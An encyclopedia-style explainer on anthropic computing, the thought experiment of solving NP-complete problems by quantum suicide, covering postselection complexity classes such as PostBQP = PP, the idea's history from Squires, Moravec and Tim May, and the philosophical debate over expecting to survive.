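# Anthropic computing: solving hard problems by quantum suicide

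## What is anthropic computing, and where did the idea come from?

Anthropic computing is a thought experiment about computation and probability, from theoretical computer science and the philosophy of physics. A computer randomly guesses a solution to a problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. It then checks the guess, and if the guess is wrong, no observer remains. Any remaining observer therefore sees a correct solution, although the computer has done almost no work. The thought experiment gives nobody a reason to harm themselves. Readers having thoughts of suicide can talk to someone through a local crisis line.

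Almost every run of the procedure leaves no survivors. The argument is about whether a rare survivor's answer counts as solving the problem.

### Slow search and quick checking

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the problem's size. If the number of steps grows as a fixed power of the size, the problem takes polynomial time and counts as tractable. If the number of steps multiplies each time the size increases by one unit, the growth is exponential, and even modest cases soon take too long for any computer to solve.

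Some problems seem to need exponential time to solve, but their solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Tim May, an American engineer who wrote an early version of the scheme, liked the example of the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a route through a network of cities that passes through each city exactly once. Five cities allow at most 120 routes. May (2002) pointed out in *Many Worlds Version of Fermi Paradox* that 50 cities allow as many as 49!/2, which is about 3 × 10⁶², but checking a proposed route only means reading down a list of 50 names.

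NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, in the sense that a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, and the cryptographer Hal Finney corrected a correspondent on this point in the email exchange that May's example comes from. A proof that any quickly checkable problem needs exponential time would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no.

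The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability. Given a formula with n true-or-false variables, the task is to find an assignment of values that makes the whole formula true. There are 2ⁿ possible assignments. With 20 variables there are 1,048,576, which a laptop can test in a moment. With 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a machine that tested a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Cleverer methods solve many large formulas quickly, but not all.

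### Branches and survivors

Quantum computers at first seemed able to try every assignment at once, because describing the state of an n-bit quantum computer takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. But measuring the machine reveals only one assignment, with a probability equal to its squared amplitude. If all the amplitudes are equal, this is no better than picking an assignment at random.

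A useful quantum algorithm has to build up amplitude on the right assignment before the state is measured. In 1994 Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that an algorithm that only tests assignments, without exploiting the structure of the formula, needs roughly the square root of 2ⁿ steps to do this. That is about a thousand steps for 20 variables, but about 10¹⁵ for a hundred. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson traces the limit to the linearity of quantum mechanics. He explains that if we think of the components of the quantum state as parallel universes, linearity means the answer cannot spread from the universe that contains it to the others.

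Anthropic computing changes which outcomes have an observer and leaves their amplitudes unchanged. It is usually described using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to Hugh Everett's 1957 doctoral thesis. In this interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. A branch's weight is its squared amplitude, which equals the probability that ordinary quantum mechanics gives its outcome. Suppose twenty quantum coin tosses choose the assignment. The world then divides into 1,048,576 branches of equal weight, and if only one assignment satisfies the formula, only one of those branches contains it.

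Quantum suicide, an older thought experiment in philosophy and physics, makes an observer's survival depend on a quantum measurement. Under the many-worlds interpretation, some branch always contains a survivor. Anthropic computing makes survival depend on whether a guessed answer to a problem is right.

The scheme does not strictly need many worlds. Even in a single world, with guesses made by ordinary dice, anyone left to look at the screen would see a satisfying assignment. But with twenty variables and one solution, the chance that anyone is left is only about one in a million. Under many-worlds, somebody is certain to be left, though in a branch whose weight is also about one in a million. People disagree about whether this justifies the person who starts the run in expecting an answer.

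The neutral name for the operation is postselection, which means keeping only the runs of a computation in which a chosen event occurs and computing probabilities among those. For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses is one in four, but if you discard every run with no heads, the chance among the remaining runs rises to one in three. In a real laboratory, the discarded runs still take time. An experimenter who used postselection to find the single solution among 1,048,576 assignments would need about a million runs on average, which is no better than plain search. The supposed speed-up in anthropic computing comes entirely from nobody having to sit through the failed runs.

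### When there is no solution

The procedure fails when a formula has no satisfying assignment. Every guess is then wrong, so no branch contains an observer and nobody learns that the formula was unsatisfiable.

Aaronson's repair is to have the computer guess as before with probability 1 − 2⁻²ⁿ and do nothing with probability 2⁻²ⁿ, in which case the observer survives. A survivor who finds that the computer did nothing concludes that the formula almost certainly has no solution, since otherwise he would have expected to find himself in a branch with a correct guess.

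For n = 20, the chance that the computer does nothing is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. If a formula has exactly one solution, the computer guesses it with a probability of about one in 1,048,576. Either outcome allows survival, but a correct guess is about a million times more likely, so about one in a million survivors finds that the computer did nothing. If the formula has no solution, doing nothing is the only way to survive, so every survivor finds that the computer did nothing.

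The exponent has to be about this large. If the chance of doing nothing were 2⁻ⁿ, it would equal the chance of guessing a formula's only solution, and half of all survivors would see the computer do nothing even though a solution existed. With 2⁻²ⁿ, at most about one survivor in 2ⁿ is misled this way, and the share is smaller if the formula has several solutions.

The inference depends on counting only survivors. The computer does nothing equally often whether or not the formula has a solution, so a bystander who was never at risk would learn nothing about the formula from seeing the computer do nothing. Only someone who treats his own survival as given, and asks which kind of survivor he is, reaches the million-to-one conclusion.

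Unreliable hardware is a further difficulty. The Uehiro Centre's *If God hates the Higgs boson, we can build paradise on Earth* notes that in a lottery version of quantum suicide, the apparatus must break down much less often than the player wins. Likewise, in a computation, if the step that is supposed to leave no observer fails more often than the guess succeeds, most survivors will see a wrong assignment. For a hundred variables and one solution, the failure rate would have to be well below one in 10³⁰. I doubt that any physical device could come close, but the theory doesn't require one. The scheme is interesting for what would follow if the step worked perfectly.

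### From quantum suicide to a model of computation

The physicist Euan Squires published the idea of quantum suicide in his 1986 book *The Mystery of the Quantum World*. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, he reasoned that one branch contains the observer and the other does not, and that because nobody can observe their own absence, the observer could only ever find that they had survived. Squires concluded that the observer should always expect to survive, but his argument did not involve a computer.

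The roboticist Hans Moravec followed in 1988 with *Mind Children*. According to the Uehiro Centre, the book suggests that if a particle accelerator repeatedly failed to start, each time for an unrelated reason, this might be a sign that a working accelerator destroys the world, so people survive to notice only when it fails. May remembered the book for a betting version, in which the gambler survives only in the branches where a long shot wins, but neither version involves computation.

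Moravec did write about solving NP problems with exotic physics, but he used time travel. Moravec (1991), in *Time Travel and Computing*, imagined a circuit that receives a proposed tour of a set of cities and measures its length. If the tour is short enough, the circuit outputs the same tour; if not, it outputs the next one on the list. A time machine then sends the output back to become the original input. History has to be consistent, so the only tour that can appear is a short enough one, which the circuit leaves unchanged. If no such tour exists, the machine sticks in an undecided state. A figure from his 1998 book *Robot*, Moravec's *"NP" solver*, adds a "probability fuse" that blows in this case. Like Aaronson's "do nothing" outcome, the blown fuse provides a possible outcome when the problem has no solution.

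The computing version of quantum suicide appears in a spoof news report from Moscow that May wrote for 1 April 1994. In it, Russian mathematicians break RSA, a widely used encryption system whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. They guess the primes at random and arrange for the world to end wherever the guess is wrong. The mathematicians who survive to hold a press conference have therefore succeeded every time. They call the running time "Nondeterministic Pollyanna Time", a pun on nondeterministic polynomial time, which NP abbreviates.

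The spoof occasionally resurfaced on mailing lists. In January 1999 Bill Stewart, a member of the cypherpunks list for cryptography enthusiasts, recalled seeing the general idea somewhere, and May (1999) claimed it as his own in *Factoring by Blowing Up the Earth*. May reposted the full text on 30 December 2002 to the everything-list, a forum for discussing the hypothesis that all possible universes exist.

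In a thread on time-travel computing, Jesse Mazer described a machine that guesses a solution, checks it, and sends a message back in time to change the guess if it is wrong, so that every wrong guess leads to a contradiction. May (2002) replied in *Many Worlds and Oracles* that the world with the wrong guess could end instead. The two schemes are closely related, but Mazer's allows no consistent history with a wrong guess, while May's allows one in which nobody is left to see it.

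In the same message, May credited Moravec with the idea. The credit for the computing is May's, though, since the only thing he cited from *Mind Children* was the bet, and he called even that "not very convincing". Later that day, May argued that if branches could communicate, some of them would have had the power to contact or colonise ours, and none has. He concluded that the branches are out of reach and that, for practical purposes, many worlds are no different from one.

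Programmers tell a similar joke about sorting, often under the name "quantum bogosort". The algorithm shuffles a list by a quantum process, checks whether it is in order, and destroys the universe if it is not. The joke has no agreed author or date. As with satisfiability, there are many possible answers, but each is quick to check. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and checking one takes only 19 comparisons. However, ordinary computers can already sort lists quickly.

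Both jokes avoid the flaw that Aaronson had to repair. Every list has a sorted order, and every RSA number has two prime factors, so some branch always contains a right guess. Factoring is in NP, because a proposed answer can be checked quickly by multiplication, although May wrote in 2002 that it was not known to be. Nobody knows whether factoring is NP-complete, so a trick for factoring alone might not carry over to satisfiability.

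Aaronson turned the joke into a research question. In *The Amazing Power of Postselection*, the abstract of a talk for the quantum information conference QIP 2005, he asked what problems a quantum computer could solve for someone who counted only the universes in which it produced a desired output. His answer was exactly the class of problems called PP. In a February 2005 paper, he surveyed physical proposals for solving NP-complete problems, from soap bubbles to time travel, and proposed calling a computation "anthropic" whenever its output can affect how likely its user is to exist.

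The name comes from the anthropic principle in cosmology, which holds that certain features of the world are as they are because otherwise nobody would be here to ask about them. Aaronson thought applying this idea to computing raised a difficulty, because theories of computation normally place the user outside the machine, supplying an input and waiting for an output. If the output can determine whether the user exists, it is no longer clear that the user can be left out of the model.

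## How much could a computer do if it could discard its failed runs?

A theorist can leave the user out of the model by treating postselection as a basic operation, like flipping a coin, and asking which problems it makes easy. A classical computer that could discard its failed runs would solve NP-complete problems efficiently, and probably not much more. A quantum computer with the same ability could also tell whether at least half of all candidate solutions are correct, which most complexity theorists think is far harder.

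### Classical postselection

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no problems, such as whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. BPP is the class of such problems that a randomised computer can solve in polynomial time, giving the right answer on every input with probability at least 2/3. The choice of 2/3 hardly matters, because repeating the run and taking a majority vote quickly shrinks the error.

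PostBPP is BPP with postselection added. Each run produces an answer and a verdict on whether to keep the run. In *PHYS771 Lecture 17*, Aaronson requires the answer to be right with probability at least 2/3 among the kept runs. Some runs must be kept, but they can be exponentially rare.

Han, Hemaspaandra and Thierauf had already defined an equivalent class, BPP_path, without mentioning postselection. In BPP_path, different sequences of coin flips can have different lengths, and every complete sequence, or path, counts equally. A path that continues with more flips splits into many paths and so counts for more, which can have the same effect as discarding the others. Suppose a computer flips 20 coins and only one of the 1,048,576 possible results is a success. It stops at once after any other result, but after the success it flips 40 more coins and ignores how they land. The successful result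 then accounts for about 1.1 trillion paths, and all the other results together make up about one path in a million.

A computer with postselection can also simulate BPP_path. It pads every short path with extra coin flips until all paths have the same length. A path that stopped three flips early becomes eight paths, so the computer keeps one and discards the other seven.

PostBPP contains NP, because guessing, checking and very occasionally doing nothing is a PostBPP algorithm. It also contains MA, a version of NP in which the checker may flip coins and err with small probability. PostBPP is itself contained in PP, which can be shown by counting each discarded run as one vote for yes and one for no, and each kept run as two votes for its own answer. The discarded runs cancel out, so the kept runs decide the majority. If one run in 1,048,576 is kept and its answer is yes, then yes wins by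 1,048,577 votes to 1,048,575.

PostBPP also lies inside the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP from questions of the form "is there an x?" to questions such as "is there an x such that for every y there is a z?" Each alternation between "there is" and "for every" adds a level. Aaronson's lecture places PostBPP quite low in the hierarchy. PostBPP can solve any problem that an ordinary computer could solve by sending one batch of questions to an NP solver, and a randomised computer with the same access could solve any problem in PostBPP. If randomness adds no real power here, as a standard conjecture implies, all three can solve the same problems.

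Postselection can also favour some answers over others without ruling any out. Suppose each n-bit guess x has a score f(x) between 0 and 1, and the computer keeps a run with probability 2^(−k·f(x)), so it keeps runs with lower scores more often. Together, the guesses that score at least δ above the minimum then account for at most 2ⁿ × 2^(−kδ) times as many kept runs as the lowest-scoring guess. For n = 20, δ = 0.01 and k = 4,000, that factor is about one in a million, so almost every kept run has a guess that scores within 0.01 of the minimum.

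The exact minimum is harder to find, because costs that differ only in a late digit need an enormous k. The usual method is to ask whether any guess has a cost below some threshold, then raise or lower the threshold depending on the answer, but postselection works poorly when questions depend on earlier answers. Aaronson explains in *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* that the first computation always has a tiny chance of error, which a second postselection can magnify.

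For example, suppose there are 20 variables and only one guess costs less than 0.5. In the right history, the computer finds that guess, with a chance of one in a million, and next tests 0.25. No guess costs less than that, so the run survives only if the computer does nothing, with a chance of one in 1.1 trillion. In the wrong history, the computer does nothing in the first round, concludes that no guess costs less than 0.5, and next tests 0.75. If half of all guesses cost less than that, the run survives easily. Wrong histories therefore outnumber right ones by about 500,000 to one. Making the first "do nothing" outcome much rarer fixes this for two questions, but the exponent in its probability has to roughly double with each further question.

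### From quantum postselection to PP

PostBQP is the quantum version. A quantum computer runs for polynomial time, and the user measures two of its qubits. The user keeps or discards the run based on the first qubit and reads the answer from the second. Among the kept runs, the answer must be right with probability at least 2/3.

PostBQP lies inside PP because a PP machine can determine which of two quantum outcomes is more probable. In Richard Feynman's formulation, the amplitude of each final outcome is a sum of contributions from exponentially many paths through the computation. Each contribution is positive or negative and is easy to compute on its own. The probability is the square of that sum, which expands into a sum over pairs of paths. To learn the answer, one compares the total for "keep, yes" with the total for "keep, no". A PP machine does this by putting the positive terms for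 yes and the negative terms for no on one side, putting the others on the opposite side, and determining which side is larger. Discarded outcomes count equally on both sides, so they don't affect the result.

Aaronson proved that the reverse also holds, so PostBQP equals PP. Suppose s of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits pass a quickly computable test. A PP machine has to decide whether s is at least half of 2ⁿ. Padding the problem ensures that s is never zero.

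The quantum computer first puts all 2ⁿ strings into superposition, each with its test result attached. It then applies a Hadamard gate, the quantum operation that turns a definite bit into an equal superposition, to every bit of the string, and keeps the run if they all come out 0. One qubit remains, in a state proportional to

(2ⁿ − s)|0⟩ + s|1⟩.

This step succeeds at least half the time, so it needs no special power. The qubit's amplitudes now encode the count, but measuring the qubit would not reveal whether s is just above or just below half.

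A Hadamard gate on this qubit replaces the two amplitudes by their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The difference is 2ⁿ − 2s, which is positive if fewer than half the strings pass and zero or negative otherwise. The computer prepares a control qubit with amplitude α on |0⟩ and β on |1⟩, and applies the Hadamard gate only in the |1⟩ part. It then postselects on the counting qubit being 1, which leaves the control qubit in a state proportional to

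αs|0⟩ + β(2ⁿ − 2s)/√2 |1⟩.

The computer must still find the sign of the second amplitude. It tests for the state |+⟩, in which the amplitudes of |0⟩ and |1⟩ are equal and have the same sign. If 2ⁿ − 2s is positive, some ratio β/α makes the two amplitudes nearly equal. If 2ⁿ − 2s is negative, the amplitudes have opposite signs for every ratio. Nobody knows the right ratio in advance, so the computer tries every power of two from 2⁻ⁿ to 2ⁿ.

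For n = 3 there are eight strings. If three pass, the amplitudes are 3α and 1.41β, and setting β/α = 2 makes them about 3 and 2.83. If five pass, they are 5α and −1.41β, and no ratio makes them match. The probabilities of finding |+⟩ are as follows.

| β/α | 3 of 8 strings pass | 5 of 8 strings pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 56% | 46% |
| 1/4 | 62% | 43% |
| 1/2 | 72% | 36% |
| 1 | 89% | 24% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 7% |
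| 4 | 91% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 75% | 13% |

If exactly four pass, the second amplitude is zero and every ratio gives |+⟩ with a probability of 50%. When fewer than half the strings pass, at least one ratio gives |+⟩ with a probability of at least about 97%. When half or more pass, no ratio gives it with a probability above 50%. Repeating each test n times takes only n(2n + 1) tests in all and separates the two cases more reliably as n grows.

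The extraordinary power comes from the second postselection. Suppose there are 20 variables and 524,287 strings pass, one short of half. The difference 2ⁿ − 2s is only 2, so β must be hundreds of thousands of times larger than α to balance the amplitudes. At β/α = 2¹⁸, the counting qubit comes out as 1 in only about one run in 92 billion.

Computations that depend on such rare events can still tolerate some noise. *Computational complexity of injective projected entangled pair states* (2025) proves that for a standard kind of noise, below a fixed error rate, a redesigned circuit with additional postselected qubits stays close to the ideal output however large the computation is. This is plausible because repeated checks rarely all fail. If ten independent checks each miss a bad run once in a thousand times, all ten miss it only once in 10³⁰ times. Anthropic computing would also need checks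 that fail independently, but a single faulty device might make them all fail.

### Why quantum computers gain more

The proof works because amplitudes, unlike ordinary probabilities, can be negative, so interference can subtract one count from another. This difference can be made exact in a simplified setting that counts only an algorithm's queries, which are its individual looks at the input. The probability of a yes among the kept runs is then one polynomial in the input bits divided by another, and the number of queries limits the polynomials' degree. *Rational approximations and quantum algorithms with postselection* (2014) shows that, up to a factor of two, the fewest queries a postselected quantum algorithm needs is the lowest degree of any such ratio that approximates the right answers. *Post-selected Classical Query Complexity* (2018) gives a similar result for classical algorithms,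 except that the polynomials can have only positive coefficients.

*Rational degree is polynomially related to degree*, by Matt Kovacs-Deak, Daochen Wang and Rain Zimin Yang (January 2026), implies that an error-free postselected quantum algorithm can reduce the number of queries by at most a polynomial factor when the function has a definite answer on every input. This answered an open question of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, as he noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The result makes the tiny "do nothing" probability look less like a technicality. Searching a long list with postselection takes only a few queries if a minute chance of error is acceptable, but the exponential saving disappears if no error is allowed.

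### What the theorem was good for

The theorem gave a short proof of an old result about classical computing. When John Gill defined PP in 1972, he asked whether it is closed under intersection, meaning that if two questions are each in PP, so is the question of whether both answers are yes. Running both machines and checking whether both say yes does not work. If each says yes with probability 51%, both answers are yes, but both machines say yes only 26% of the time. If the probabilities are 90% and 40%, the second answer is no, yet both machines say yes 36% of the time. The question stayed open for eighteen years, until Beigel, Reingold and Spielman answered it using ratios of polynomials.

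With postselection the proof is almost immediate. The computer runs a PostBQP algorithm for each question, keeps the run only if both algorithms would keep it, and answers yes if both do. Each answer is reliable, so the combined answer is too. Fortnow and two colleagues had tried a similar approach in 1990, looking for a class that seemed weaker than PP and was easy to prove closed under intersection, but turned out to equal PP. Aaronson writes that their approach lacked only quantum mechanics. He noticed the connection about a year after proving that PostBQP = PP, a proof that he says in *PostBQP Postscripts* took him about an hour.

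Aaronson originally wanted to understand why quantum mechanics has the rules it has. In 1998 Abrams and Lloyd had shown that almost any nonlinear version of the theory would let computers solve NP-complete problems quickly. Aaronson found that gentler changes have similar effects. One allows linear operations that do not preserve total probability, and rescales the final state before measurement. Shrinking the amplitude of every unwanted outcome then amounts to postselection, and the resulting computers have exactly the power of PP. *Computational Complexity and Simulability of Non-Hermitian Quantum Dynamics* (2025) shrinks unwanted amplitudes in the same way using non-Hermitian dynamics, equations that physicists often use for systems that lose energy or particles to their surroundings.

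Another change would be to make probabilities proportional to the fourth power of the amplitude instead of the square. A computer could then split an unwanted branch of amplitude a into 2ᴷ equal pieces, each with amplitude a/2^(K/2). The squares of these amplitudes add up to a², so under the real rule the branch's total probability would stay the same. But their fourth powers add up to only a⁴/2ᴷ, so with K = 40 the branch keeps only about a trillionth of its weight. Aaronson proved that any fixed exponent other than two would let a quantum computer solve at least every problem in PP. He suggests that if such computers seem too extravagant to exist, this may help explain why the exponent is two, but the argument only persuades someone who already thinks they are impossible.

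The theorem has had more influence on the study of quantum experiments. Some quantum devices are too limited to run every quantum algorithm but could run any PostBQP computation if their users could postselect. Suppose a classical computer could sample from the outputs of such a device with the right probabilities. Discarding the sampler's failed runs would then solve every PP problem, which would put PP inside PostBPP. Seinosuke Toda proved that an ordinary computer with access to a PP solver can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. Since PostBPP is low in the hierarchy, the hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Most theorists think the hierarchy does not collapse, so they conclude that no such classical sampler exists.

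Bremner, Jozsa and Shepherd used this argument for a restricted family of quantum circuits, and Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov used it for networks of photons. *A sharp interaction-degree threshold for simulating QAOA* (2026) applies it to a quantum method for optimisation problems. The experimenter never has to discard any runs, because the postselection happens only in the proof. However, the basic argument rules out only samplers that get the probabilities of even exponentially rare outputs nearly right, and a noisy quantum device would not meet that standard either.

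### Two errors in the original paper

About ten years after the paper appeared, Aaronson published corrections to two mistakes in it. His definition of PostBQP had required only that the chance of keeping a run not be zero. Michael Cohen, a student in his class, asked what would happen if the chance were doubly exponentially small, around 1 in e^(2ⁿ). A PP machine might then be unable to keep track of it. Piotr Achinger showed that chances this small can occur if the gates use numbers such as 0.1101000000000001000…, whose 1s are spaced increasingly far apart, because contributions from different paths can cancel almost perfectly and leave an extremely small remainder. With sufficiently strange numbers, PostBQP would contain problems far harder than those in PP.

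The simplest repair is to require that the chance of keeping a run be no less than exponentially small. *Modifications of Quantum Computation and Adaptive Queries to PP* (Miloschewsky and Podder, 2025) defines the class this way. The usual gates satisfy this condition, as do all gates whose entries are algebraic numbers, the solutions of polynomial equations with integer coefficients. Greg Kuperberg had proved this and written to Aaronson about it months earlier, but Aaronson had dismissed the issue as "pointless mathematical hairsplitting".

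Ryan O'Donnell and Cem Say found the second mistake. Aaronson had claimed that a quantum computer able to send a batch of questions to a PostBQP solver would be no more powerful than PostBQP itself. They noticed that the same reasoning would prove a statement about another class, AM. That statement was known to be false when all the computers involved had access to a certain oracle, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question in a single step. The reasoning would apply equally with the oracle, so it had to be wrong. It fails when the computer chooses its questions at random, because questions that lead to more kept runs then count for more, which biases the choice. The claim holds if the computer fixes its questions without using randomness. The mistake does not affect PostBQP = PP or the proof about intersection.

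### Beyond PP

A measurement in the middle of a computation can add power if postselection doesn't change the probabilities of its outcomes. Miloschewsky and Podder study quantum computers that measure, look at the result, and then postselect separately within each outcome. Such a machine has the same power as a randomised computer that can question a PP solver repeatedly, using each answer to choose the next question. Machines that could copy an unknown quantum state, or undo a measurement, would also have this power. Survivors of an anthropic computation would not gain this extra power if they were weighted by their branches, because an early result that made later survival unlikely would have fewer survivors, as in the threshold example above.

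Time travel would let a computer do even more, at least in the model that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1991. Moravec's circuit needed a single answer that did not change when sent round the loop. Deutsch required only that the probabilities of the states be the same on leaving the time machine as on entering it. If a circuit flips a bit and sends it back in time, neither 0 nor 1 is consistent, but an equal mixture of the two is.

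This lets a computer do a long calculation in one short step. The circuit receives a snapshot of the calculation's memory and an answer bit, and advances the snapshot by one step. When the calculation finishes, the circuit writes the result into the answer bit and restarts the calculation. The only consistent mixture contains every snapshot in equal proportion, each with the right answer. The calculation can take exponentially long as long as each snapshot is small, so Deutsch's model can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. It can't solve any problem outside PSPACE. PSPACE contains PP, and most theorists think it is larger. Jesse Mazer's version of time travel, in which a wrong guess has no consistent history at all, works more like postselection.

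### What nobody has proved

P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is contained in NP, NP in PostBPP, PostBPP in PostBQP (which equals PP), and PostBQP in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that even P and PSPACE differ, so the evidence that quantum postselection is more powerful than classical postselection is conditional. If the two were equally powerful, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

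Classical postselection adds power to an ordinary computer if and only if P and NP differ. If P equals NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy, which contains PostBPP, reduces to P. If they differ, PostBPP contains problems outside P. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* still listed the question as open on 3 December 2026. Fortnow wrote that day, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that he believes P and NP differ but sees no good approach to a proof. Researchers had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow satisfiability must be, which briefly lowered Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026) put it at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

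PP could differ from P even if NP did not, since counting solutions may be hard when finding one is easy. In November 2026 two proofs settled an algebraic version of this question, VP versus VNP. They show that no polynomial-sized sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a function of a table of numbers that is as hard to compute as counting the solutions to an NP problem. But ordinary computers can also manipulate individual bits, and Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that we still don't know whether they could count solutions in polynomial time. If they could, PP would equal P, and even quantum postselection would not let computers solve more problems in polynomial time.

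## Should the person running it expect to see the answer?

The theorems about postselection assume that discarding a failed run always works, but a real device would sometimes fail. Even if the device worked perfectly, physicists and philosophers disagree about whether the person who starts the run should expect to survive it.

### When the equipment can fail

Suppose a formula has n variables and exactly one satisfying assignment, and the observer survives a wrong guess with probability ε. The guess is right with probability 2⁻ⁿ. It is wrong, but the observer survives anyway, with probability (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ε. So a survivor holds the right answer with probability

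2⁻ⁿ / (2⁻ⁿ + (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ε).

A device that fails once in a million uses sounds reliable, but it is good enough only for small formulas.

| Variables | Chance of a right guess | Survivors with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 49% |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 0.09% |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | about 1 in a million |

Each extra variable halves the chance of a right guess, so ε must also halve to keep the odds the same. For 99% of survivors to hold the right answer, ε can be at most about one in 100 million with 20 variables, and about one in 10¹⁴ with 40.

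The "no solution" verdict is more fragile because it relies on the computer doing nothing, which happens with probability only 2⁻²ⁿ. If there is no solution, people can also survive because the device fails, with probability ε, so the share of survivors who see the computer do nothing is only about 2⁻²ⁿ/(2⁻²ⁿ + ε). With 20 variables and a failure rate of one in a million, that is about one survivor in 1.1 million, and the others see a wrong guess. For nearly all survivors to get the "no solution" verdict, ε must be far below 2⁻²ⁿ.

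A survivor with a wrong guess still has evidence that no solution exists, provided ε is known and far below 2⁻ⁿ. With 10 variables and the same device, only about one survivor in a thousand would hold a wrong guess if a solution existed, so a wrong guess is strong evidence. With 20 variables, half of all survivors would hold a wrong guess even if a solution existed, so it is hardly evidence at all.

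Mistakes in the checking program are harder to notice. Suppose the program wrongly accepts one assignment in 100,000. With 20 variables, about ten wrong assignments pass as well as the right one, so about ten in eleven survivors have a wrong answer. Running the same program again will not reveal the error. If the program instead rejects the one right assignment, the only survivors of a perfect device are those for whom the computer did nothing, and they wrongly conclude that the formula has no solution.

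### What everyone else sees

On any interpretation of quantum mechanics, onlookers at a 20-variable run will see a death and no answer 1,048,575 times out of 1,048,576. Under many-worlds, the branches where a run with n variables succeeds still have a total weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

The death step doesn't create any of that weight. If the computer displayed every guess, the branch with the right one would still exist, and the users in all the other branches would be alive and could try again. Gidney (2015) made a related point on his computer science blog about a quantum algorithm for satisfiability that would be fast only if retries took no time.

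The survivor and the onlookers can disagree only if onlookers remain after a failed run. *Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP* (Baumann and Rolandi, 2026), an April Fools' joke dated 1 April 2026, proposes a version in which none remain. A quantum circuit puts all n-bit strings into superposition and records in an extra qubit whether each string is a solution. A final operation then removes every observer in the universe from the branches where the string is not a solution. The remaining observers all see the right answer, so they agree that the problem was easy. The paper correctly concludes that this only moves the exponential growth "from runtime to body count". The circuit has no "do nothing" option for formulas without a solution.

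Despite the paper's title, the scheme would not prove that P equals NP. That would require an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm that works on every input without relying on luck. Whether one exists is a mathematical question, so the answer cannot depend on who is alive. The survivors could test whether they had such an algorithm by switching off the final operation. Their machine would go back to guessing wrong, whereas a real polynomial-time algorithm would keep working. This contradicts Baumann and Rolandi's claim that the survivors could not tell their situation from one in which P equals NP.

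A working scheme would instead count against a claim about physics, Aaronson's NP Hardness Assumption, which is that no physical process can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. As he explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), this assumption implies that P and NP differ but is stronger, because it covers every kind of computer that the laws of physics allow. It could therefore be false even if P and NP differ.

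### The case for expecting to survive

Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, developed Squires's argument that observers should expect to survive because they cannot observe their own absence. He distinguished the view from outside the world, which is one evolving quantum state, from the view of an observer inside it. He imagined an experimenter who has an even chance of surviving each of a series of quantum measurements. If measurements have only one outcome, she should expect to survive perhaps one or two rounds and then perceive nothing. Under many-worlds, exactly one observer has perceptions both before and after each round, and Tegmark concluded that she would perceive survival "with 100% certainty".

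If he is right, someone who starts an anthropic computation should be certain of seeing the answer, however many variables the formula has.

According to Tegmark, the argument requires that the outcome depend on a truly quantum event and that death come before the observer can notice which branch she is in. He did not think the argument made anyone immortal, because ordinary death is usually a gradual loss of awareness. He later wrote that if it did apply to ordinary death, he should expect to be the oldest person on the planet.

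Anthropic computing may not meet the timing condition as well as it seems to. The computer has to check its guess before the final step, and if the world has already branched by then, a copy of the user is alive in every branch during the check. Some defenders of many-worlds, including the physicist Sean Carroll, use such moments to explain quantum probability. They argue that an observer who does not yet know which branch he is in should give each possibility a probability in proportion to its weight. A user who could think during the check should then give a guess at 20 variables a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Baumann and Rolandi's circuit avoids this interval, at least in theory, by checking all the strings in superposition before the result affects any observer.

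### The case for following branch weight

Mark William O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a preprint from September 2025, calls people who accept Tegmark's conclusion "immortalists" and those who reject it "mortalists". Many prominent supporters of many-worlds are mortalists, including Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace. They hold that branch weight should guide expectations and choices here just as probability would in a single world.

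The most detailed mortalist argument comes from Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*. He defines "measure" as the amount of consciousness that has a given experience, and takes it to be proportional to branch weight. The effective probability of an experience is its share of the total measure. In ordinary life the total stays constant, so people can treat measure and probability as the same thing, but the total shrinks when observers die. After a 20-variable run, the survivors' share is 100% because nobody else is left, but their measure is about a millionth of what the user's was before.

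Mallah asks what would change if the losing copies lived on for a few minutes. In a computation, nearly every copy of the user would then see a wrong answer and know he was about to die, and running the machine would clearly have been a bad idea. Nothing passes from those copies to the survivor when they die, so he ends up in exactly the same state as if they had died instantly. Mallah concludes that killing the losing copies faster does not make the outcome any better.

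Members of the everything-list debated the paper that February. Standish (2009) objected that quantum mechanics does not determine the size of the state after a measurement, and that physicists conventionally rescale it so that the probabilities add up to one. Mallah answered that rescaling makes sense only as a convenience in calculation or if the other branches have disappeared. Quentin Anciaux thought that only relative measure was meaningful, so there was no absolute amount of consciousness to lose. The rescaling is postselection. It gives correct probabilities for a survivor but does not settle what the user should expect beforehand.

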